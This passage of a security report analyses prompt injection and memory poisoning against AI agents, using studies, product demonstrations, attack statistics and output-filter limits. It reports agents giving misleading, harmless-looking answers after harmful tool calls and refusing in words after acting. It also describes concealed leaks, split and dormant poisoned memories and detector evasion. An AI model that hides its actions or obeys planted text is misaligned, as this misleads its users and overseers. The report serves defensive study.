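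Planted content entered the agent's context every time when it was in a file or memory that the application always loaded, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it. When it didn't load, the agent had usually never run a search.

Success depended most on the attacker's aim. False facts, like the print shop's false account number, succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, changes to the agent's actions in 35.5%, and changes to its preferences in 6.8%. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent can accept a new fact as background knowledge, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. When agents loaded planted content but didn't act on it, the most common reason was that they had kept their existing criteria.

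Four openly available detectors missed most of the attacks in both sessions. They flagged between 0% and 14.8% in the session where the text was planted, and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the later session, when the stored text came back into the context.

### Checking memories when the agent saves them

A developer could have each new memory checked before the agent stores it. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested how far this goes, using 1,227 cases, ten models and three memory designs. They divided the attacks into three levels:

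- **Single record:** one entry is openly harmful, such as a false address for a company's server.
- **Combined records:** several entries each look harmless, and the harm appears only when the agent loads them together.
- **Dormant record:** one entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-month report.

With no defence, the agents gave the attacker's intended response in 62.55% of cases. The rates were 45.37% for single records, 51.73% for combined records and 76.72% for dormant ones. GPT-5 had a higher overall rate (66.87%) than GPT-4o (54.67%), so newer models were not reliably safer. Text that arrived through tools or from other agents did more damage than text typed by a user, and a store that kept passages intact was more vulnerable than one that broke them into separate facts.

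Checking records for consistency when they were saved cut the rate for single records to 4.77%, but only to 22.54% for combined records and 27.80% for dormant ones. The check examines one record at a time, before anyone knows when the agent will load it or what it will load with it. In the invoice example, the attack might be split across three notes that each look harmless: one says that the print shop has two accounts, another says that it prefers the newer one, and a third gives a number.

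Giving more weight to reliable sources at loading cut the rate for combined attacks to 17.04% but left it at 71.79% for dormant ones, so neither check could replace the other. A combination of defences did best, with an overall rate of 10.7%, and the agents' accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

To confirm that the planted records were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed them from what the agent had loaded and repeated the request. Between 88.9% and 95.7% of the poisoned answers became clean, depending on the level. This is encouraging for cleanup after an attack, provided defenders can find every record involved.

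Torres and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about defending at both points. Their July 2026 study tested 16 scenarios on agents whose memories already held a simulated week of work. Emails and calendar invitations changed the agents' later behaviour in about 60% of tests. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the attacker a message meant for the colleague.

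The effect also depended on how an agent treats its memories. ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples to learn from, was the least affected, at 28–63% depending on the model. But ExpeL obeyed a standard prompt injection in 92% of tests, far more than any other agent. The agents stored the standard injection about as readily as the specially written messages, but they seldom loaded it again, so it changed their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of tests.

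Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, in which a model scores each candidate memory on criteria such as its source and potential for harm. In the strictest version, a second model looks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first. A separate screen checks memories again when the agent loads them. Together these checks reduced the attack's average success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of performance on ordinary office tasks. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, so the rates are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers also chose the scoring weights by intuition.

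### Four cases in real products

The first two cases come from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red. In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue and not a security concern. The next month Rehberger sent a more serious demonstration, described in the blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and from then on the Mac app sent everything the user typed, and every reply, to a server Rehberger controlled, even in new conversations.

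In September 2024, OpenAI released a fix that closed the route by which the app leaked data, which it had already restricted in the web version the previous December. This removed the worst consequence of the attack, but when Rehberger published the post, websites could still plant false memories that could mislead the user.

Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes Rehberger's demonstration on Google's Gemini, in which a user uploaded a document and asked for a summary. The user's next routine reply then appeared to approve saving a memory, as in the conditional commands that Dash and colleagues describe. Gemini stored invented details about the user, including an age of 102, and repeated the age when asked.

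Rehberger reported this in December 2024. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact to be low but did not rule out a fix. That assessment is reasonable for a joke about someone's age, but it would be harder to defend for a false allergy or account number. Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory and links to the list, so an attentive user could notice a false entry. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), a February 2025 entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls the corruption permanent, which seems too strong for a list that users can inspect.

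Google had responded to earlier attacks on Gemini much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Techzine reports that Google restricted the links Gemini could display, which closed a known way to leak data, but took no further steps against the underlying prompt injection.

The third case, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* from October 2025, is also a demonstration. The researchers built their own travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a service for developers. Someone posing as the victim gave the assistant the address of a malicious page and asked about it. The assistant answered normally, but Bedrock's end-of-session summary included the attacker's instructions. Bedrock adds such summaries to the assistant's system instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep them for up to 365 days. In a later session, the assistant sent the conversation history to the attacker's server while handling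 the user's requests.

Unit 42 says that this is an example of the general problem of prompt injection, not a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on the prompt-attack policy in Bedrock Guardrails, its filtering feature. The researchers had left Guardrails off, so they didn't test that claim. Xie and colleagues found that four detectors did badly on similar attacks, but they didn't test Amazon's.

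Only the last of the four cases involves real use. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that carry hidden instructions to remember a company favourably. Over 60 days, its researchers found about 50 different such instructions in links sent by email. The instructions came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Some instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, while the most aggressive put whole passages of marketing copy into its memory. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons to a website were freely available and advertised as a way to improve a site's visibility in AI answers.

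Microsoft, which also sells one of the targeted assistants, says it has added protections to Copilot and is still adding more. These include filters for known attacks, separation of users' instructions from outside content, and settings that let users view and delete memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

The report counts attempts but not how many of them changed a recommendation. The 6.8% success rate that Xie and colleagues found for planted preferences suggests many would fail. But the agents in their tests usually had criteria for choosing. A finance chief who asks only for the best cloud provider gives the assistant none, so a remembered endorsement could have more influence.

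## Why attackers go for the input

A thief who wanted the small firm's money could steal the office manager's banking password or infect an office computer, but companies have spent decades learning to prevent both. Emailing the invoice assistant instead costs almost nothing, and the assistant can already make payments.

### Reaching an agent without an account

An outsider needs a login or a flaw in the code to misuse most software, but an agent that reads incoming material takes in text from people who have neither. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that an attack may work "without any input directly from the user", since some assistants process new material on their own.

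*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Security researchers staged the six below to show what was possible in real products.

| Date | Product | Where the text was planted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Slack AI | Message in a public channel | Leak from private channels |
| July 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Web form for sales enquiries | Leak of customer records |
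| August 2025 | Google Assistant | Calendar invitation | Control of home devices, covert surveillance |
| August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | Code, bug report or web page | Attacker's code ran on the computer |
| August 2025 | Cursor | Ticket in a work-tracking system | Theft of login credentials |
| December 2025 | Gemini Enterprise | Shared document, invitation or email | Leak of company data |

Anyone on the internet can fill in a sales form or send a calendar invitation. Slack's "public" channels are open only to members of a company's workspace, so the Slack attack needed an insider or a stolen account. An outsider without an account can therefore reach an agent only if its owner lets it read material from strangers, such as the emails that the invoice assistant reads.

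People who plant prompt injections on the open web mostly put them on their own sites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 15,387 injections on web pages. The site's operator had written 78.4% of them, and 20.1% were in material that a platform hosts for other businesses, such as job adverts. Only 1.4% were in comments and other user contributions. The main data source leaves out most social media, where the share from users might be higher.

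### Borrowing the user's permissions

An attacker gains little by getting text to an agent unless the agent can do something the attacker can't. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing authority it holds for another purpose. Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A company let customers run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software. The compiler had permission to write to the folder that held the company's billing records, because it logged its own usage there. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

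The print shop can't forward mail from the firm's inbox or pay itself from the firm's account, but the assistant can do both. If the print shop's email misleads it, the bank and the mail server have no basis for rejecting the assistant's requests, because the payment is properly authorised and the mail request comes from an approved program.

Hardy's compiler was easier to protect because the system could have checked whether the customer who named the file had permission to write to it. With the invoice assistant, though, the office manager did ask for a payment and has permission to make one. The attacker's text changes the details partway through, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows who chose them.

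How much an attacker can gain therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says a browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk". Researchers have accordingly turned to coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to passwords and keys. These assistants account for 7 of the 21 cases that Brodt and colleagues list from 2025 and January 2026, and for none of the 15 earlier ones.

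### Plain language is enough to try

Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection, whereas attacking a database requires some knowledge of SQL. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) examined text planted on real web pages and classified the methods attackers used to get past a model's safeguards. Persuasion, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85.2%, and technical disguises were rare. Many attackers don't write their own text. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their collection.

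Text this crude seldom works. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models, 1.2% for large open models, and 0.6% for both medium-sized open models and closed commercial ones. It peaked at 8% when small models received a page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts are hidden from visitors. About 13% of runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, which partly explains the low rates.

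The models in this test had no tools, so a real agent might behave differently. But the result fits the earlier experiments, in which conventional injections mostly failed and payloads refined by trial and error did far better. Refining a payload takes skill, time and usually a similar system to practise on. People who argue that prompt injection is both easy and dangerous tend to combine the ease of conventional injections with the effectiveness of refined ones.

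### One page, many agents

A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try many times for the price of one attempt. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it, with no further work by the attacker. The expected profit from a planted page is roughly

$$E = N \cdot p \cdot v - c$$

where $N$ is the number of agents that read the page, $p$ the chance that each one complies, $v$ the value to the attacker of each success, and $c$ the cost of planting the text and getting it read. If 100,000 agents read a page and 0.6% comply, the attacker has 600 successes.

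Few pages attract that many agents, and attracting them costs money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both sets of attackers first had to manipulate search results so that agents would find their pages. A page meant for everyone also can't be tailored to a particular agent's tools or its user's habits, which lowers $p$.

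Some demonstrated attacks increase $N$ on their own. Morris II, a worm researchers built in 2024, made email assistants copy the planted text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants read it. AgentHopper did something similar in December 2025 with coding assistants and shared code repositories.

Google's threat-intelligence teams explain attackers' past behaviour similarly. Indirect injection seemed exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't reliably do what the attacker wanted. The teams expect this to change because agents can now do more, which raises $v$, and because attackers are using agents to automate their own work, which lowers $c$.

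### What people plant on web pages

To find out how common planted instructions are, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 known phrases and then checked the matches, because many pages with such phrases are articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They gathered the rest of their collection from two databases of internet-connected servers.

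| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, business, source or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Site owners who dislike automated visitors seem to have written a large share of the injections. Many of these texts, like Alibaba Cloud's messages, are prompt injections regardless of motive, but few look like crimes.

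The search would have missed subtle wording, most text in other languages, and pages served only to AI agents. It also couldn't detect a false claim that contains no instruction, so it doesn't measure how common context poisoning is on the web.

Google also searched Common Crawl for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Its April 2026 report describes pranks, requests to add context to summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data or delete files, and most of these came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

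Unit 42's account is more alarming. It says attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique and describes twelve cases, including a phishing site that imitated a betting company and pages that tried to make agents buy a subscription. The most elaborate, first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Across all the pages Unit 42 detected, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting prohibited content approved (9.5%).

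The difference in tone arises partly because Unit 42 grades severity by what the text asks for, not by what it could achieve. One case it rated critical is a notice in a personal website's footer asking for a company's contact data. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against these attacks. The scam advertisement is better evidence of criminal intent, since its author had an obvious financial motive and put real effort into it. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-review system in actual use.

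### Are attacks increasing?

The best evidence of an increase comes from Google, which repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, they would triple in a year.

Google gave no absolute numbers, and the base was probably small. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 injections aimed at data theft and 157 that tried to make a system run harmful commands. On a base of that size, a 32% rise would be about 50 more injections, which a few enthusiasts could write in an afternoon. Common Crawl's coverage also changes from one edition to the next. The rise is a reasonable sign of growing interest, but three months of data can't establish a trend.

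Most of the injected pages that Khodayari and colleagues found in October 2025 already had injections a year earlier. They looked up archived copies and found injections on 93.1% of them three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. These figures don't show that injections became more common, because the sample included only pages that had an injection in October 2025 and missed any injection removed before then. The percentages would fall in the same way even if the total number had stayed constant.

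Both studies count attempts, and neither measures how many agents obeyed a planted instruction outside a test. More people were probably planting malicious text in early 2026 than a few months before, but it is unknown whether more of them were succeeding.

### The kill chain

Security analysts use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps in an attack, because defenders can stop the attack by breaking any necessary step. Brodt and colleagues apply it to what they call promptware, meaning planted text that works like malicious software. Their chain has seven stages:

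1. **Initial access:** the planted text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the hijacked model looks for files, tools and accounts it can use.
4. **Persistence:** the text survives in memory, or in a document the application will retrieve again.
5. **Command and control:** the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
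6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. **Actions on objective:** the agent steals data, moves money or runs the attacker's code.

An attack can skip stages. Paying a supplier breaks no rule, so the print shop's false bank details only have to enter the context, stay in a saved note and redirect a payment.

In the paper's table, 22 of the 36 cases went through at least four stages, though the number is 21 in its abstract. The 22 include none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case went beyond five stages. Only two cases achieved command and control through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT in October 2024 and the other against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026.

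The stages are easier to reach than their names suggest. A message that stays in a Slack channel counts as persistence, because Slack's assistant may retrieve it again. The entry under privilege escalation is often "instruction override", which is what most people call prompt injection. An attack can therefore reach four stages with one planted message that the assistant finds and obeys.

The paper also covers prominent studies and incidents, most of them demonstrations. Researchers demonstrated attacks with more stages as products gained memory, tools and connections to one another, and such demonstrations are more likely to become prominent. The trend is good evidence that products now give attackers more to work with, but poor evidence about what criminals are doing.

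Freysa was a public game in which people paid for each attempt to persuade an AI agent to hand over the prize money in its cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 someone succeeded and won $47,000. Brodt and colleagues cite this as the first real financial loss, but the money was a prize and wasn't stolen. The companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories are a better example of real attempts at commercial gain.

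### First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents

On August 4, 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models, which is separate from the list for agents. Prompt injection ranked first, as in previous editions. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP admitted prompt injection would not have made the top ten if recorded incidents alone had determined the ranking.

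Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how both can be true. OWASP based three-quarters of the result on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on recorded incidents. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and, according to Cyber Security News, from collections of reported AI harms. Misinformation had the opposite pattern, with few votes and many incidents.

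OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

Some evidence supports this. Developers have trained recent models to resist familiar injections, and the closed models tested by Khodayari and colleagues rarely obeyed the ones found on real web pages. But defences can hold down the number of incidents only if attackers try often, and the web searches found few serious attempts. Security teams also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk came second, and its votes and incidents agreed closely. The argument is also hard to refute, because if many incidents show that a risk is serious and few show that teams are fighting it well, no count could move prompt injection down the list.

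A simpler possibility is that attackers had little interest in these attacks, which is how Google interprets the period up to early 2026. Stolen passwords and fake invoices still work against people, and until recently few agents could move money.

Under-reporting probably matters too, because people can't report attacks they haven't noticed. Vendors may also decide that a report doesn't describe a security flaw, as OpenAI did with Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory, and such cases may never enter a vulnerability database. A new European reporting duty took effect on September 11, 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere".

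Some prompt injection cases may be counted under other categories. If the print shop's email made the assistant forward the firm's bank correspondence, an analyst could file the incident under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, which is OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Reports usually begin with the damage, and the victim may never learn what the agent had read. Some incidents in the last two categories, which came second and third on the list, may therefore have started with planted text.

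OWASP could test this with its existing data by recording separately how each of the 6,639 incidents began and what harm it caused. If many of the leaks began with planted text, the low count is partly due to labelling.

Testing the other explanations would require new data. Email providers and AI companies could publish how many injections they block per million messages or pages. A high rate, with successful attacks concentrated on poorly defended applications, would support OWASP's explanation. Researchers could also run decoy agents with fake bank accounts and no special protection, then count the attempts to rob them. If few attackers tried, low interest would be the better explanation. To measure under-reporting, auditors would need to compare the attacks found in a random sample of real agents' logs with those the owners had reported.

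Until someone collects such data, low interest among attackers fits the evidence from the public web better than strong defences do. That evidence doesn't cover email or private documents, where a criminal can choose a victim whose agent can make payments. It also predates many agents with that kind of access, so a low count of past incidents is little reassurance to the firm with the invoice assistant.

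## Why checking only the output comes too late

A developer who has run a chatbot probably already has an output filter and can easily apply it to an agent's answers. But in the invoice example, that filter runs only after the assistant has sent the money.

The case against relying on such a filter has four premises:

1. An agent acts before it answers.
2. Some of its actions cannot be undone.
3. The final answer need not mention them.
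4. A saved memory outlasts the session.

In the agent loop, tool calls always come before the answer, and the delayed effects of poisoned notes support the point about memory. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action. The claim that the answer doesn't have to mention the action is about how models behave, so it needs evidence.

A small formula shows how the premises combine. Let $H_1$ be the harm done before the answer and $H_2$ the harm that would follow it. Let $d$ be the probability that the filter flags the answer, and $r$ the share of the earlier harm that someone can reverse after an alert. If an alert also prevents all the later harm, the expected harm is

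$$(1 - d\,r)\,H_1 + (1 - d)\,H_2$$

Even a perfect filter, with $d = 1$, leaves $(1 - r)\,H_1$. If the answer shows no sign of the attack, $d$ is close to zero and the filter prevents almost nothing.

### One invoice, from request to answer

Suppose the print shop's email contains an invoice, a false notice of a new bank account, and a sentence telling the assistant to forward the firm's recent bank correspondence to an outside address. In the worst case, the assistant falls for both the notice and the instruction:

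1. The office manager asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice. There is no harm yet.
2. The assistant finds the email and reads it. The planted text is now in the context, but nothing has left the firm.
3. The assistant forwards the bank correspondence. **First harm:** an outsider has the firm's private mail.
4. The assistant pays €480 to the new account. **Second harm:** the money is gone.
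5. The assistant saves a note that the print shop has changed banks. **Third harm, delayed:** the note can misdirect later payments.
6. The assistant writes that it has paid the print shop's invoice for €480. **The output filter sees something for the first time.**
7. The office manager reads the message and moves on.
8. A month later, in a new session, the assistant loads the note and pays the wrong account again.

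The message in step 6 contains no threats, secrets or suspicious links. To flag it, the filter would need to identify the account that received the money, and the message doesn't include that information.

If the filter did raise an alarm, the bank might still recover the payment, provided the office manager called quickly. Someone could delete the note if the alarm prompted them to check the assistant's memory. But the leak can't be undone, because the outsider has already seen the correspondence. A late check therefore helps most against the poisoned note, which has not yet done any harm, and least against the leak.

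### Harmless answers after harmful actions

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's answer reveals a leak. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and text planted in the page told it to send a secret from its context to a server the researchers controlled. The agent did so in 423 of 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 runs with clean pages.

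The set-up favoured the attacker. The model was small (7 billion parameters), the researchers put the secret directly into its context, and the system prompt contained little beyond the format for tool calls. We can therefore infer little about a well-defended product from the 88.1%. The 95% is more useful for the timing argument, because a summary doesn't need to list the agent's web requests. But it counts answers that looked harmless, not how often a particular filter missed something.

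An answer can also contradict what the agent did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models forbidden requests in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, along with tools that could carry them out. Every model sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message, so anyone who read only that message would have recorded a safe refusal. This happened 219 times in several thousand runs even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised.

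Two studies from October 2026 found that models can refuse a request in words and still make the tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that openly available models declined a request in words after they had already issued the call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behaviour with tools. At worst, models made the call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

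The harmful requests in these three studies came from the user, so none of the studies measures prompt injection. But they show that a model's words can fail to match its tool calls even when no attacker has arranged it.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest test of whether attackers can arrange it was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, took part in the work. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

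The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, a user made an ordinary request, and the participant controlled one piece of outside material the agent would read. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the planted text is in a marketing email. In a successful attack, the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. An output filter would be checking a tidy summary of the other emails.

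In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always that the answer gave no sign of the planted text or the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. Seven scenarios tested only the action, and two tested only the answer.

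Excluding four pilot scenarios, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 remaining scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, the kind most like the invoice assistant, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents.

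The two tests also give a rough idea of how often a harmful action comes with a clean answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action, its answer also passed about 53% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 23.7%. The other answers revealed something or failed another criterion, even though the participants were trying to conceal the attack. An output filter might have caught some of these answers, too late to stop the action but perhaps soon enough to warn the user.

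Those percentages probably overstate concealment. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. They had little reason to submit an attempt if the response revealed the attack.

The attackers also had advantages that an outsider, such as the person who emails the invoice assistant, would normally lack. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could watch which tools the agent had used. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get one turn with the agent. An attacker who can exchange several messages with it might do better.

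Other limits affect the comparison between models. Participants chose where to spend their effort, and the organisers judged each submitted attack only once, although the same text did not always work a second time. Most models ran with their extended reasoning switched off. All the models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The competition's most important limitation for judging output filters is that the organisers asked vendors to turn their filters off, so the results don't show how many of the 8,648 attacks a filter would have caught. They do show that attackers can often get a harmful action together with an answer that doesn't reveal it, which is the third premise.

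### A normal answer built on a false fact

Planted material can also make the answer itself wrong. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant for the print shop's bank details and types them into the firm's accounting software. The assistant makes no tool call that an attacker could misuse, and the output filter checks the answer before the office manager sees it. But if the account number came from a poisoned file, the filter, like the detectors tested on memory attacks, can't identify it as false without an independent record.

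### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the company Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. An outsider sent an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the instructions led it to put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. To display the answer, the application automatically loaded the image, which sent the address, with the data in it, to the attacker.

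"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot, as they normally would. They might have noticed a broken image, but nothing else.

According to the reconstruction in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attack got past three of Copilot's safeguards: a detector for planted instructions, an output filter that removed links to outside sites, and a restriction on where the application could load images from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it in June. It reported no known use of the flaw against customers, so EchoLeak was a demonstration. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

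In EchoLeak, Copilot's link filter ran before the application displayed the answer, but it failed to catch the address used to leak the data. A better filter could have stopped the leak, so EchoLeak doesn't quite prove that output filters are too late, though it is often cited as proof.

The case shows that displaying an answer is an action that can cause harm, because it can make the application fetch something from the internet. A filter that ran after the answer was on the screen, or that reviewed saved conversations overnight, would have been too late. A check on tool calls alone would also have missed the leak, because Copilot didn't send the data with a tool call. Willison (2025) noted at the time that a dozen other products had already had similar leaks.

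ShadowLeak, a related demonstration from 2025, is a better example of the timing problem. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent sent the data while it was still working, before there was an answer to filter. The request also came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen no sign of it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

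### What output filters do well

A plain chatbot takes no actions before it answers, so the timing argument doesn't apply to it. If a user asks for instructions to build a weapon, the harm is in the answer itself, and an application that holds the answer back until a filter has checked it can prevent that harm completely. The same is true when an agent is about to show one customer another customer's home address, or to publish its answer on the firm's website.

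Holding the answer back until it is checked makes users wait, because many applications otherwise display text as the model produces it. A filter can instead check the text as it appears and cut the answer short, but the user may already have read part of it. For most office questions, a short wait is tolerable.

An output filter can also use more information than an input filter, since it can check the request and the answer together. A harmless-looking question sometimes produces a harmful answer, which only the output filter could catch.

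Filters vary widely in how often they catch a jailbreak in the model's answer after missing it in the prompt. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two small filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. When a prompt got past a filter, they gave it to a model and had the same filter read the answer. Llama Guard 2 stopped 33–41% of these answers, depending on the model, and ShieldGemma stopped 10–17%.

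These rates are low, but the test was hard on the filters. It kept only prompts that each filter had failed to recognise, and it used models that others had modified to answer harmful questions. The rates also count every answer, whether or not it was harmful. Both filters are old, and larger ones may do much better. The experiment gives no reason to drop output filters, since checking the output caught some material that checking the prompt had missed.

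### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several mathematical results on the impossibility of a perfect filter are too narrow to justify giving up on checking outputs, though people sometimes cite them as a further reason to do so.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give the cleanest version. A policy is a set $B$ of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or passes it. An exact guard blocks everything in $B$ and passes everything else. If the model could in principle produce any string of text, then

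$$\text{an exact guard exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}$$

A set is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether a given string belongs to it.

If $B$ is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is an exact guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string $w$ is in $B$. They search through prompts until they find one that can produce $w$, which must exist because the model can produce any string. Then they give the prompt and $w$ to the guard, and its verdict is the answer, so $B$ is decidable.

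A program can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no program can decide for every piece of code whether it would ever delete a file. Deciding that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. When a policy is undecidable in this way, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argued that filtering outputs by meaning can be undecidable, and that a user may combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one.

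Amer and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't establish how often a guard errs in practice. A guard that is wrong about infinitely many strings might still be right about nearly all the ones people encounter. Real answers also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them and an exact guard exists in principle, though it might take longer than the age of the universe to run.

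Speed is the subject of Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the first version of the paper with the filter tests. Their result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard example is to compute

$$f(n, r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes $p$ and $q$. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start from $r$ and square it $t$ times, one after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows $p$ and $q$, can first reduce the exponent to $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$, and gets the answer quickly from $r^e \bmod n$.

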